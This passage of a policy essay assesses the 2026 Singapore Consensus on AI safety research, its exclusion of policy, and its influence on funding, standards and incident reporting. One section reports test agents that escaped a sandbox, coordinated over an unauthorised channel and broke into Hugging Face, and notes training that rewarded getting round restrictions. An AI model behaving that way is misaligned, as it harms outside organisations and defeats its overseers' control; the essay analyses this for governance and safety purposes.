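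The American source fits the principle of least privilege less closely. Working with an industry consortium, the standards agency NIST suggested grading how far to trust an agent by how and where it operates. This is compatible with least privilege, but an organisation could adopt the grades and still give a highly trusted agent more access than it needs. Bengio and colleagues cite no EU source for the principle, but they call it one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, while noting that it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

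Companies in both countries follow similar practices. OpenAI's coding agent has no network access by default and can change files only in its current workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both files and network access, because an attacker who controls one can use it to get around a limit on the other. Huawei's cloud division warns users of OpenClaw against granting permissions with one click to save time. Alibaba, a Chinese company, and the American firms Cisco and Okta also wrote a technical framework together for authorising agents' actions. This is a small example of the cooperation between rivals that the Consensus recommends.

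### Recording agreement and recommending a rule

Bengio and colleagues write that American, Chinese and Singaporean bodies all advise limiting what agents can reach. This is a factual claim that readers can check against the guidance, and contributors could accept it whether they wanted a law or thought companies should decide for themselves. A recommendation that governments require least privilege would have raised further questions, such as who must comply, who inspects them and what the penalty is, and the contributors would probably have disagreed about those.

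Agreement between sources is weaker evidence for a principle than it looks, because the sources are not independent. IMDA says it worked with government agencies and leading companies to collect best practices, and its framework cites documents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services. Singapore's guidance therefore matches company practice partly because it draws on that practice. Bengio and colleagues cite the same companies. Common roots in computer security would also produce similar advice in different countries. The advice may still be right, but several sources that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

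The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus gives advice as well as recording agreement. Each principle comes with practical guidance, such as "scope permissions to the current task". One stated goal is to identify similarities between regulatory frameworks that could support mutual recognition, where one country accepts another's approvals. Its discussion of least privilege includes the statement that "governance frameworks must turn the same scrutiny on deployers", which is a recommendation to rule-makers, although it does not propose a specific rule.

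### What the conclusion asks of governments

In the 2025 edition, the planning committee called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. In the 2026 conclusion, Bengio and colleagues go further, writing that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient" and "need to be complemented with robust policies". They add that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in managing AI risks, since market incentives did not prevent some incidents that researchers had long known how to mitigate.

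Sexual deepfakes are a likely example. In their chapter on risk assessment, Bengio and colleagues blame the rise in such images partly on commercial providers that lack effective safeguards. If a company could have installed a known safeguard but did not, it needs a reason to install it, and further research would not provide one.

The conclusion also addresses geopolitics. Bengio and colleagues write that framing progress in AI as "an adversarial race between global powers" serves no country's people. They are more cautious about racing itself, which they say may be against people's shared interests if it involves cutting corners on risk management. They name neither the United States nor China, so contributors from both could accept the passage, but it still takes a position on how governments should think about each other.

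In its most specific request, the 2026 edition says policymakers could greatly assist research by establishing more transparency and "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers. It does not say that governments should compel developers to report, although companies often gain little by volunteering bad news. By presenting reporting as something scientists need, the Singapore Consensus can ask for a policy without leaving the subject of research.

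Singapore has since taken this idea to other governments. At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Prime Minister Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). His proposal may owe more to that summer's break-ins than to the Consensus, though it is consistent with the Consensus.

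### How far the boundary moved

Most of the research list still follows the rule excluding policy. Bengio and colleagues do not compare licensing systems, propose penalties or discuss which country should do what. The note for policymakers mostly rearranges technical topics, so it fits the rule reasonably well. The main exception is the research on institutions for agents.

Outside the list, the 2026 edition does include policy research. Its companion report compares official guidance, which is policy research in the ordinary sense. Bengio and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in the summary, where they write that the meeting identified managing agents' risks as a direction for "technical and governance research". The rule excluding policy appears in the main report's introduction and the companion report has its own goals, so the two do not formally contradict each other, but Singapore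 published them together under one name.

Press coverage has not focused on this change. The Decoder, a German technology news site, noted that the 2025 edition intentionally left political questions out. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* similarly describes the 2026 edition as setting global priorities for technical safety research. These two reports are too few to show how officials or researchers received the new material.

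The organisers have explained the additions but not why the rule stayed. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, Teo told the UN that Singapore hosted the exchange because so much about AI risks is still unknown. That is a reason for research, and she listed Singapore's guidelines and legal changes separately. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a similar distinction in September. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he suggested a UN convention and said scientific cooperation could be a starting point even while governments disagree about how to govern AI. Both statements fit how Singapore had earlier kept its proposals for rules separate from the Consensus.

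### Why the text changed

Incidents best explain the fourth research area and the stronger conclusion, since Bengio and colleagues give them as the reason for both. The most famous incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside companies, cannot be responsible because they became public from mid-July, two months after the meeting. Bengio and colleagues had in mind earlier harms, such as sexual deepfakes, automated cyberattacks, and suicides involving chatbots.

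Incidents explain the companion report less well. It leaves out agents that competently pursue the wrong goals, which it would probably have included if fear of severe accidents had shaped it. It concentrates on problems that businesses face when they deploy agents, and describes doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. It also says that it meets a "timely and pertinent need from the industry". Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* likewise links the companion report to the growing use of agents.

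Industry also supplied much of the material. In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents, and the companion report cites responses from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon Web Services. An American government consultation therefore helped shape the text, although no American federal official is listed as a contributor.

Singapore, the host, had its own reasons to want such a report. IMDA had published its framework for agents four months before the meeting, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from Teo's ministry, presents it as the first of its kind in the world. The companion report cites IMDA's guidance under six of the ten principles, beside American, Chinese and European sources, which is useful for a country that hopes to influence global norms. Two IMDA officials were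 on the writing team, though there is no evidence that they pressed for it.

A change of writers explains less of the main report's stronger language on policy, because Casper and Mindermann had leading roles in both editions. Casper had already argued in a 2025 paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that governments should adopt policies that produce evidence about AI risks, which is close to the request in the 2026 conclusion. The new writers from Concordia AI probably had more influence on the choice of sources. A risk framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory appears under three principles, and the new writers' knowledge of Chinese guidance may help explain why such guidance appears under all ten. But Chinese agencies had published a lot on agents that spring, after OpenClaw spread, so a different team might have cited much of the same material.

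## What the documents have changed in practice

Bengio and colleagues hope that the 2026 edition will inform research funding, show where developers need to disclose more, encourage competitors to share information, and support policy frameworks. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, expressed similar hopes for the first edition. It described that edition as a research roadmap, a common language for countries that want to coordinate, and a "living document" that would change as governments, companies and civil society responded.

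There is little public evidence that these hopes have come true. In an update of its national AI strategy, the Singapore government (2026) writes that the Consensus has been "cited internationally" as a practical contribution to the research agenda, but does not say who cited it.

### A test of influence

*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026) records that a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, while moderating a panel in February 2026, mentioned the Consensus as a sign that Singapore was at the forefront of AI governance. The mention seems to have been a courtesy, since no decision depended on it.

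A better test of the Consensus's effect is to start from a later decision, such as a call for grant applications or a new standard, and check whether the people who made it cited the Consensus, made the decision after the Consensus appeared, and would probably have decided differently without it.

Influence is "shown" if all three answers are yes. It is "plausible" if the timing fits and the Consensus is linked to the decision by a citation or by an agency that worked on both, but something else explains the decision at least as well. "Not found" means that no known case meets even the standard for "plausible", though one may exist.

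The test does not count cases where a funder pays for a topic that happens to be on the list. The list covers most of the field, so nearly any safety project will match something on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a funder used the list, and that all of its safety projects would match the list if it had, compared with 90 per cent if it had not. Learning that its latest project matches would then raise the chance to only about 22 per cent.

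A citation is much better evidence that a funder used the list. If funders who use the list cite it 60 per cent of the time and other funders cite it 5 per cent of the time, a citation raises the chance from 20 to 75 per cent. Without a citation, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, so a funder who does not mention the Consensus may still have used it.

### Why governments use some assessments and ignore others

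Researchers on environmental policy have studied why some expert reports change decisions and others do not. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues, 2003) attributes the difference largely to three qualities. A report is salient if it is relevant to a choice somebody has to make, credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically sound, and legitimate if people see its process as fair to those with different values and interests. Improving one can damage another. For example, inviting more officials may make a report look fairer to governments but less scientific to researchers.

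*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), a collection of case studies edited by Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson, adds that each audience judges these qualities for itself. A report can seem sound to scientists in one country and unfair to officials in another.

The control of acid rain in Europe is a well-documented success. In 1985 European governments agreed on a protocol that required each country to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent, wherever its pollution landed and whatever the cuts cost. Meanwhile, researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which had members from both Cold War blocs, were building a computer model called RAINS. It estimated where each country's emissions came down, how much acid the soils and lakes there could absorb, and the cost of reducing the excess. Negotiators used the model to compare proposals, and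 the protocol they signed in 1994 set different targets for different countries, based partly on these calculations. The earlier flat cut is a good guide to what governments would have agreed without the model, so this case passes the test.

The Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the UN Environment Programme published in 1995, had much less effect. More than a thousand experts worked on it, it ran to over a thousand pages, and its science was credible. But the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity had not asked for it and made little use of it. It did not address a decision they were about to make, and they had little reason to regard it as theirs.

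The Singapore Consensus shares some features with both cases. Its host, like the institute near Vienna, is acceptable to both sides of a rivalry, and its contributors give it credibility. But only Singapore's government asked for it. It also does not rank its topics, which limits its salience, although the 2026 guide for policymakers may help. On this reasoning, Singapore is likely to use the Consensus most and other governments are likely to use it little. The table gives the closest case in each of five channels.

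| Channel | Closest case | Cites the Consensus? | Came afterwards? | Would have differed without it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | British-led fund for alignment research, July 2025 | Not among the lists it suggests | Yes | Probably not | Not found |
| Joint work | Singapore–Korea test of data leaks by AI agents | Not in the published summary | Probably | Probably not | Plausible |
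| Standards | Singapore's framework for AI agents, January 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Doubtful | Plausible |
| Diplomacy | Wong's proposal on incident reporting, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Plausible |
| Continued contact | Second Singapore exchange, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shown |

### Research funding

A list of research priorities should have its greatest effect on research funding. The *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), from Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, offers each project up to S$1.2 million over three years. One of its four themes is the control of AI agents, with alignment, safety and evaluation among the sub-themes. AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025 without mentioning the Consensus. The first exchange took place eleven days later, so the Consensus cannot have shaped the themes. Applications opened two weeks after the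 Consensus appeared, so applicants could have used it to choose a project.

AI Singapore also used the call to fund research that combined safety with governance, in the same year that the Consensus separated them. It wanted technical researchers to work with experts from the social sciences and humanities, and set aside up to S$300,000 of each grant for those experts.

Singapore's national plan for AI research provides the larger sum, more than S$1 billion from 2025 to 2030. MDDI's *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) reports that Teo announced the plan in January 2026, after the first edition of the Consensus. The plan covers all kinds of AI research, including ways to make models use fewer resources, and the Singapore government wants some of the new research centres to work on safety and security. The government's strategy update discusses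 the money in a chapter on research and the Consensus in a chapter on international leadership, without connecting the two. If the Consensus had guided the spending, the government would have had good reason to say so in the research chapter.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, leads the largest relevant fund, the Alignment Project. The UK government launched it with more than £15 million on 30 July 2025, less than three months after the first edition. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several foundations. According to UK AISI, the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. In the fund's research agenda, UK AISI invites applicants to look for ideas in other organisations' lists, naming Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American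 safety laboratory, as examples.

Any similarity between the fund and the Consensus may come from earlier agendas, since the 2025 edition drew on those of the British institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute already had its own specialists and agenda, so it had little need for a summary that drew on that agenda.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, follows the same pattern. It covers risks that arise when agents belonging to different people or companies interact, a subject on which the 2026 edition also recommends more work. The foundation runs the call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others. It cites a 2025 paper on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues to explain why testing models one at a time is not enough.

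The 2025 edition is now 18 months old, which is long enough for it to have appeared in a funding call, since AI Singapore took about nine months to get from its announcement to the start of projects. The 2026 edition, published in July, has not had that much time. At the second exchange, Teo welcomed offers to fund projects from the list. A grant that followed from such an offer would pass the test, but none is known so far.

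### Joint tests of AI agents

The safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have jointly tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during routine work. Singapore AISI describes 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. Agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled data, so the institutes concluded that testers cannot judge an agent's safety by whether it gets the task right. For instance, an agent that answered a customer's refund question correctly but included another customer's address in the reply would pass a test that checked only the refund answer.

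The Consensus calls for this sort of research, including benchmarks that narrow the gap between how reliable agents look in tests and how reliable they are in use. Staff of the Korean institute contributed to both editions. Singapore AISI publishes the joint evaluation and the 2026 edition on the same web page, but its summary of the evaluation does not mention the Consensus.

The network of AI safety institutes is a better explanation. Both countries belong to it, and its members began testing models together in November 2024, five months before the first Singapore exchange. In a later round in mid-2025, they tested agents, including for leaks of sensitive information. So the two institutes already had a partnership, a method and a subject. They would probably have run the test without the exchange, though it may have helped their staff get to know each other.

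Singapore also runs a regional challenge in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. In 2026, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that China took part in an earlier round and presents the challenge as a separate initiative from the Consensus. Chinese and other Asian experts have therefore worked together on testing, which goes further than commenting on a shared list, but this cooperation cannot be credited to the Consensus.

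### Standards

IMDA organised both exchanges and wrote Singapore's framework for managing AI agents, which it published eight months after the first edition, so it was well placed to turn research priorities into guidance. But Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, gives a different origin for the framework. She said that Singapore developed it "with industry inputs" and was updating it that day with case studies from companies such as PwC and Workday. She mentioned the Consensus only afterwards, as part of work with safety researchers going on "in parallel".

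The update came out the day after the second exchange ended, so its case studies must have been ready before the meeting. The framework, however, clearly influenced the companion report, which draws on it.

The Consensus might eventually have more effect on technical standards for testing. Singapore is helping to develop ISO/IEC 42119-8, which its government expects to be the first global standard for testing generative AI. The committee writing it has to decide which tests are precise and repeatable enough to include, and both editions of the Consensus call for research on such tests. If the standard adopted a method that laboratories had developed in response to the Consensus, that would be strong evidence of influence. The government does not currently claim that the Consensus has influenced the standard.

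### Wong's proposal on incident reporting

The most prominent use of the Consensus so far came at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders hosted it to follow up their September call for control of frontier AI, and 22 countries and the European Commission took part. Prime Minister Wong proposed that interested countries start a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he said they should build on existing efforts, and gives the Singapore Consensus and the work of a UN scientific panel as examples. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* calls the Consensus a "useful foundation" in its account of his remarks.

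Countries in the pilot would first agree on common incident categories and what information to record. They would then work out how to collect and exchange reports securely. After trying this, they would decide whether to build something larger. Wong suggested that small groups of countries from different regions take the lead, rather than starting with an "elaborate new international architecture."

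Developers currently provide most of what is known about the safety of frontier models. Wong pointed out that governments and businesses also use the models, and see serious failures and near misses that existing rules may not require anyone to report. For example, a hospital might discover that a filter had stopped an agent from sending patient records to the wrong address. Other hospitals using the same agent would want to know, even though nobody was harmed.

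The Singapore–Korea test suggests that users notice when an agent fails at its task but may not notice when it succeeds and leaks data along the way. A pilot that collected only what users regarded as failures would miss many of these cases, so its categories would have to include mishandled data even when the agent completed its task. Both editions of the Consensus recommend research on monitoring agents, which could help users find such cases.

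Wong's proposal passes the first two parts of the test, since he referred to the Consensus and spoke after both editions had appeared. Bengio and colleagues had also listed shared incident reporting as a need in every policy area they covered. But the idea has other sources. The OECD published definitions of AI incidents in May 2024, a year before the first edition, and the September leaders' call included a request that governments share reports of serious ones. Three days later, Tan Kiat How named incident reporting as a subject on which countries could agree, according to The Straits Times. By then, the break-ins by AI agents had made the need obvious. Wong could have made the same proposal without the Consensus, though he could not have cited it as a Singaporean achievement.

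Wong's proposed voluntary pilot for sharing cross-border AI incident reports has not started. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but gave no timetable and did not say that the leaders had accepted Wong's idea. If those experts adopt incident categories from research on the Consensus list, the case for the Consensus's influence will be much stronger.

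Other governments have taken up the subject through a separate agreement, a non-binding declaration led by France in November that promises "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and incidents in which people lose control of AI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the first governments to endorse it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. The signatories also plan to publish a collection of risk assessments in a standard format so that people can compare models. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the contents but expected them to fail without regulators to follow up. The French agreement has an advantage over Wong's pilot because it includes the companies, which hold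 most of the information.

### The second exchange

The clearest effect of the first exchange is that a second one took place. Its organisers described it as a continuation, and its participants revised the first edition. The Singapore government ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, the Frontier Model Forum and Concordia AI, so an American campaigning organisation, an industry body and a Chinese safety organisation all thought it worth their time. (A photograph caption in the strategy update counts 12 countries, while the 2026 edition counts 13.)

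Senior scientists from the two countries already met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety and would have continued to do so without the exchange. The exchange matters more for staff of companies and institutes who do not attend the dialogues. Contributors from Chinese companies joined in 2026, which suggests that the contact was widening. However, most of the 2025 contributors did not return, so most individual relationships may not have lasted from one meeting to the next.

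Teo has said that Singapore will commit "time and treasure" to this work for the long term, and The Straits Times already describes the exchange as annual. Regular meetings are useful even if nothing else follows, because people who know each other can talk quickly in a crisis. During the break-ins of July 2026, for instance, it would have been valuable for a safety researcher at a Chinese company to ask an American counterpart what had happened. There is no public evidence yet that anyone has used contacts from the exchange this way, but that means little because such calls would probably be private.

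### Uptake in the United States and China

The Consensus's influence would matter most in the United States and China, which build the strongest models, but there is too little evidence to assess it there. Someone would have to search US agency documents, company safety policies, and Chinese-language government and academic texts for references to the Consensus. Without that search, it would be misleading to report that no references were found.

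The 2026 edition's request for better reporting by the leading developers is easier to check. In the United States, no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Some states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that American companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets deadlines for reports. A new federal task force is working on ways to report break-ins and other incidents, but it is not a regulator.

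China's government has more power over its companies. Its internet regulator recently called for monitoring of models' behaviour, traceability, safety testing and safeguards against loss of control, as Delo also reports. These measures resemble several principles in the companion report, but that may be because the report drew on earlier Chinese guidance. Authority is divided among several ministries and agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models, so China too may struggle to collect the information that the Consensus asks for.

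The leading companies' safety policies mostly predate the Consensus as well. The 2026 edition cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks from 2023 and a Google one from 2025 as examples of commitments to assess risk. These policies helped to shape the Consensus, so similarities don't show that the companies adopted it. OpenAI highlighted Singapore's safety institute in an article in September 2026, which Teo found encouraging, according to CNA. But the article was about safety standards, and the institute builds testing tools.

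### Safety research and the growth of capabilities

Bengio and colleagues write that Singapore organised the second exchange to drive investment in safety research, so that it keeps pace with growing AI capabilities. A year after the first edition, they found that "investments in AI capabilities continue to outpace safety efforts". Revenues from frontier models had risen by more than 400 per cent in a year, and AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, the smallest of which produces roughly $500 billion.

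Bengio and colleagues give no total for safety spending. The first round of Britain's Alignment Project came to about $36 million, which is less than 0.01 per cent of $500 billion. The comparison covers only one fund and leaves out companies' own safety spending, which they rarely publish. Government budgets for testing are also small. According to Delo, the main American testing centre has $15 million a year and the British institute has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

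Counting research papers is another way to measure the balance. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of AI research published between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety papers was growing quickly, but the figures end three years before the first edition, so they provide a baseline for measuring later change but cannot show whether the Consensus made any difference.

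A higher share in 2026 or 2027 would not show that the Consensus had an effect either. The July break-ins frightened governments and companies into paying more attention to safety, and would probably have done so without any list of priorities. The Consensus could more easily have affected how funders divided the extra money among topics. Researchers could test this by comparing funding for topics that the 2026 edition added or moved up, such as societal resilience, with funding for topics that appeared in both editions in much the same form. If money moved towards the newly emphasised topics after July 2026, and funders cited the Consensus as a reason, the first grade in the table would have to change.

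## What leaving policy out costs

The Consensus has had little visible effect outside Singapore, and a critic could blame the exclusion of policy for this. A list of technical problems can help a funder choose research topics, but it does not set out what a company must do. Critics can point to five possible costs. Developers may ignore existing safety methods. Nobody in particular has to act on the text. Companies and governments may use it as cover. The Consensus may settle contested questions without open argument. Experts may spend their time on whatever is easiest to agree on. The evidence is much better for some of these costs than for others, and several would remain even if the organisers dropped the exclusion.

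### Safety methods that went unused

Bengio and colleagues blame weak market incentives for some recent incidents that could probably have been prevented by established methods such as monitoring and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). They drafted this before the year's most famous incident became public, so that incident is a fair test of their claim.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. METR and Redwood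 Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated independently and found that 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

| What went wrong | Did a remedy exist? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests | Yes, OpenAI already monitored much of its other work | A rule requiring monitoring of every such test |
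| Staff saw warning signs in May and June but let the tests continue | Yes, they could have stopped the tests | A clear rule on who must stop a test, and when |
| The test environment had flaws that nobody knew about | Partly | Better knowledge of its weaknesses |
| Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions | Partly, since OpenAI had fixed most of the cases it had found | A reliable way to catch the rest |

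Monitoring is the clearest example of a method that went unused. OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious steps. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because the system is newer than the one OpenAI had in July, and OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight during its investigation. Still, the estimate is more credible because it is embarrassing for OpenAI to publish.

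Staff also had chances to stop the tests. One team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff on call decided the tests did not need to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, a rule that would not have required new science to adopt earlier.

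Nobody outside OpenAI has explained why the staff let the tests continue. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review does not cover the earlier warnings. A critic complains in the LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that OpenAI's own report includes essentially nothing about its employees' reasoning.

The same critic thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as "mostly prosaic", meaning one that ordinary engineering can fix. Some arithmetic supports this. After the breach, OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Suppose this cut each agent's chance of trying from 10 per cent (an invented figure) to 0.1 per cent. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one would try is still 1 − 0.999^1200,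 or about 70 per cent. In July, one agent found a way in, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it.

Full safeguards would also have defeated the purpose of the tests. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards to see how far the models could go. Monitoring and a rule for stopping tests would not have interfered with that purpose, and would probably have prevented the breach or cut it short. In this incident, then, the main thing missing was an obligation to adopt these measures. But they would not have removed the models' tendency to attack outside systems in order to pass a test, and no known method reliably does.

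### What the law required

An obligation can come from a company's own rules or from the law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition, as summarised in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), concerns access to a model's weights, physical harm or catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls, which sounds close to what happened. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

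Every three months, large developers must also send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Quarterly reporting is slow compared with this breach, in which the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a company counts as large.

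The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But the model that did most of the damage never reached the market, and The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have wanted a rule that binds its competitors as well. It had reason to think they needed one, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests (The Straits Times).

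The best reply to this evidence is that a policy chapter in the Singapore text would not have created the obligation. California's legislature had already passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should have accepted that version. Legislators therefore already had the idea of a stricter law, and it failed for political reasons that more policy research might not have changed.

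Bengio and colleagues also note that developers use their strongest models internally first, without outside oversight, and say the risks are hard to manage partly because of "regulatory grey areas". Because the scope rule limited them to proposing research, they suggest secure infrastructure that would let authorities learn about internal uses that meet regulatory thresholds, and studies of why organisations fail to apply the safeguards they have. Such work would help a regulator that already had the power to question developers.

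### Decisions that nobody has to take

The research list does not assign topics to funders, set deadlines or include requests for companies to change their conduct. An example from February 2026 shows the kind of decision it does not cover.

That month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. The new one drops the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

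Researchers can help establish whether a safeguard is adequate, but they cannot settle whether Anthropic should stop when its safeguards are inadequate and a competitor is carrying on. A simple game shows why. Suppose two companies both lack adequate safeguards, and each outcome has an invented score for each company that counts both profit and safety.

| | The other company pauses | The other company continues |
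|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and score 1, though both would prefer to pause together and score 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If a government imposed a penalty worth 2 on any company that continued without adequate safeguards, continuing would score 2 if the other company paused and −1 if it did not. Pausing would then be better in both cases.

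If research made safeguards cheaper, companies would face the choice less often. Better ways of verifying a pause would make a joint one easier to trust. The Singapore Consensus recommends research on both, but someone still has to set the penalty or negotiate the agreement.

The 2026 edition does mention rewrites like Anthropic's. Bengio and colleagues write that some companies have changed these policies after a model crossed an earlier threshold or when new rules came into force, but they do not name the companies or say whether the changes made anyone safer. Two contributors work for Anthropic, and a sentence criticising their employer would have put them in a difficult position. The organisers would have risked problems like this by including policy.

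Three state lawmakers, including Wiener, were more direct after the Hugging Face breach. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI development, with independent verification. They wanted it "immediately", though not as a replacement for government action. Days later, several industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. As the game suggests, a company can refuse to pause alone and still support a joint slowdown without contradicting itself.

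Naming who should act does not ensure that they will, however. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have made specific demands of governments and developers since 2023. Anthropic made an even more specific pledge of its own, then dropped it. A request in the Singapore Consensus would have had less force than that pledge. Anthropic's reversal is good evidence that voluntary promises are fragile, but weaker evidence that leaving policy out did any harm.

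### Cover for companies and governments

Richard Ren and colleagues introduced the term "safetywashing" for misleading claims about safety in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. For dozens of models, they combined results on common ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it.

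Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capabilities. For instance, a larger model may do better on a test of truthfulness simply because it knows more facts. Its developer could then present progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for work that people justify as safety research although it has no net value for safety. They raise this warning when discussing scalable oversight, in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. Better supervision could help a company catch dangerous behaviour, but it could also encourage the company to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. They still include scalable oversight on the research list.

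A company or government could also use the Consensus to deflect calls for regulation. A company might cite its employees' contributions when lawmakers propose binding rules, and a government might point to the research list instead of regulating.

There is no known case of a company using the Consensus to argue against regulation, or of a government claiming credit for it instead of regulating. OpenAI had an opportunity in 2025, when it opposed SB 53, which California passed a few months after the first edition appeared. Two OpenAI employees had contributed to that edition, but there is no sign that the company used it in its campaign. Singapore has come closest to claiming credit for the Consensus, by presenting it as evidence of its influence on global norms. But Singapore also writes guidelines for AI companies and signed the September call for mandatory testing, so it has not used research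 as a substitute for governance.

This is only modest reassurance, because companies do much of their lobbying in private, and the Consensus may not yet be well known enough to help them argue against regulation. The text would also be awkward to cite for that purpose. Song and colleagues wrote in the first edition that technical solutions are not sufficient, and the second edition is more emphatic, so an opponent could quote either in reply.

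### Whose harms come first

Drawing up a list of priorities means deciding which harms matter most. The guide for policymakers in the 2026 edition has seven entries. Two mainly concern harm that is already common, to children and to vulnerable users, and none is mainly about discrimination, privacy or lost jobs. The main report mentions labour, inequality and privacy among subjects that researchers should study, and says that research greatly under-emphasises AI's effects on society. But the guide's entry on AI agents in the economy opens with reliability and security as obstacles to adoption, whereas a trade union would probably have begun with workers.

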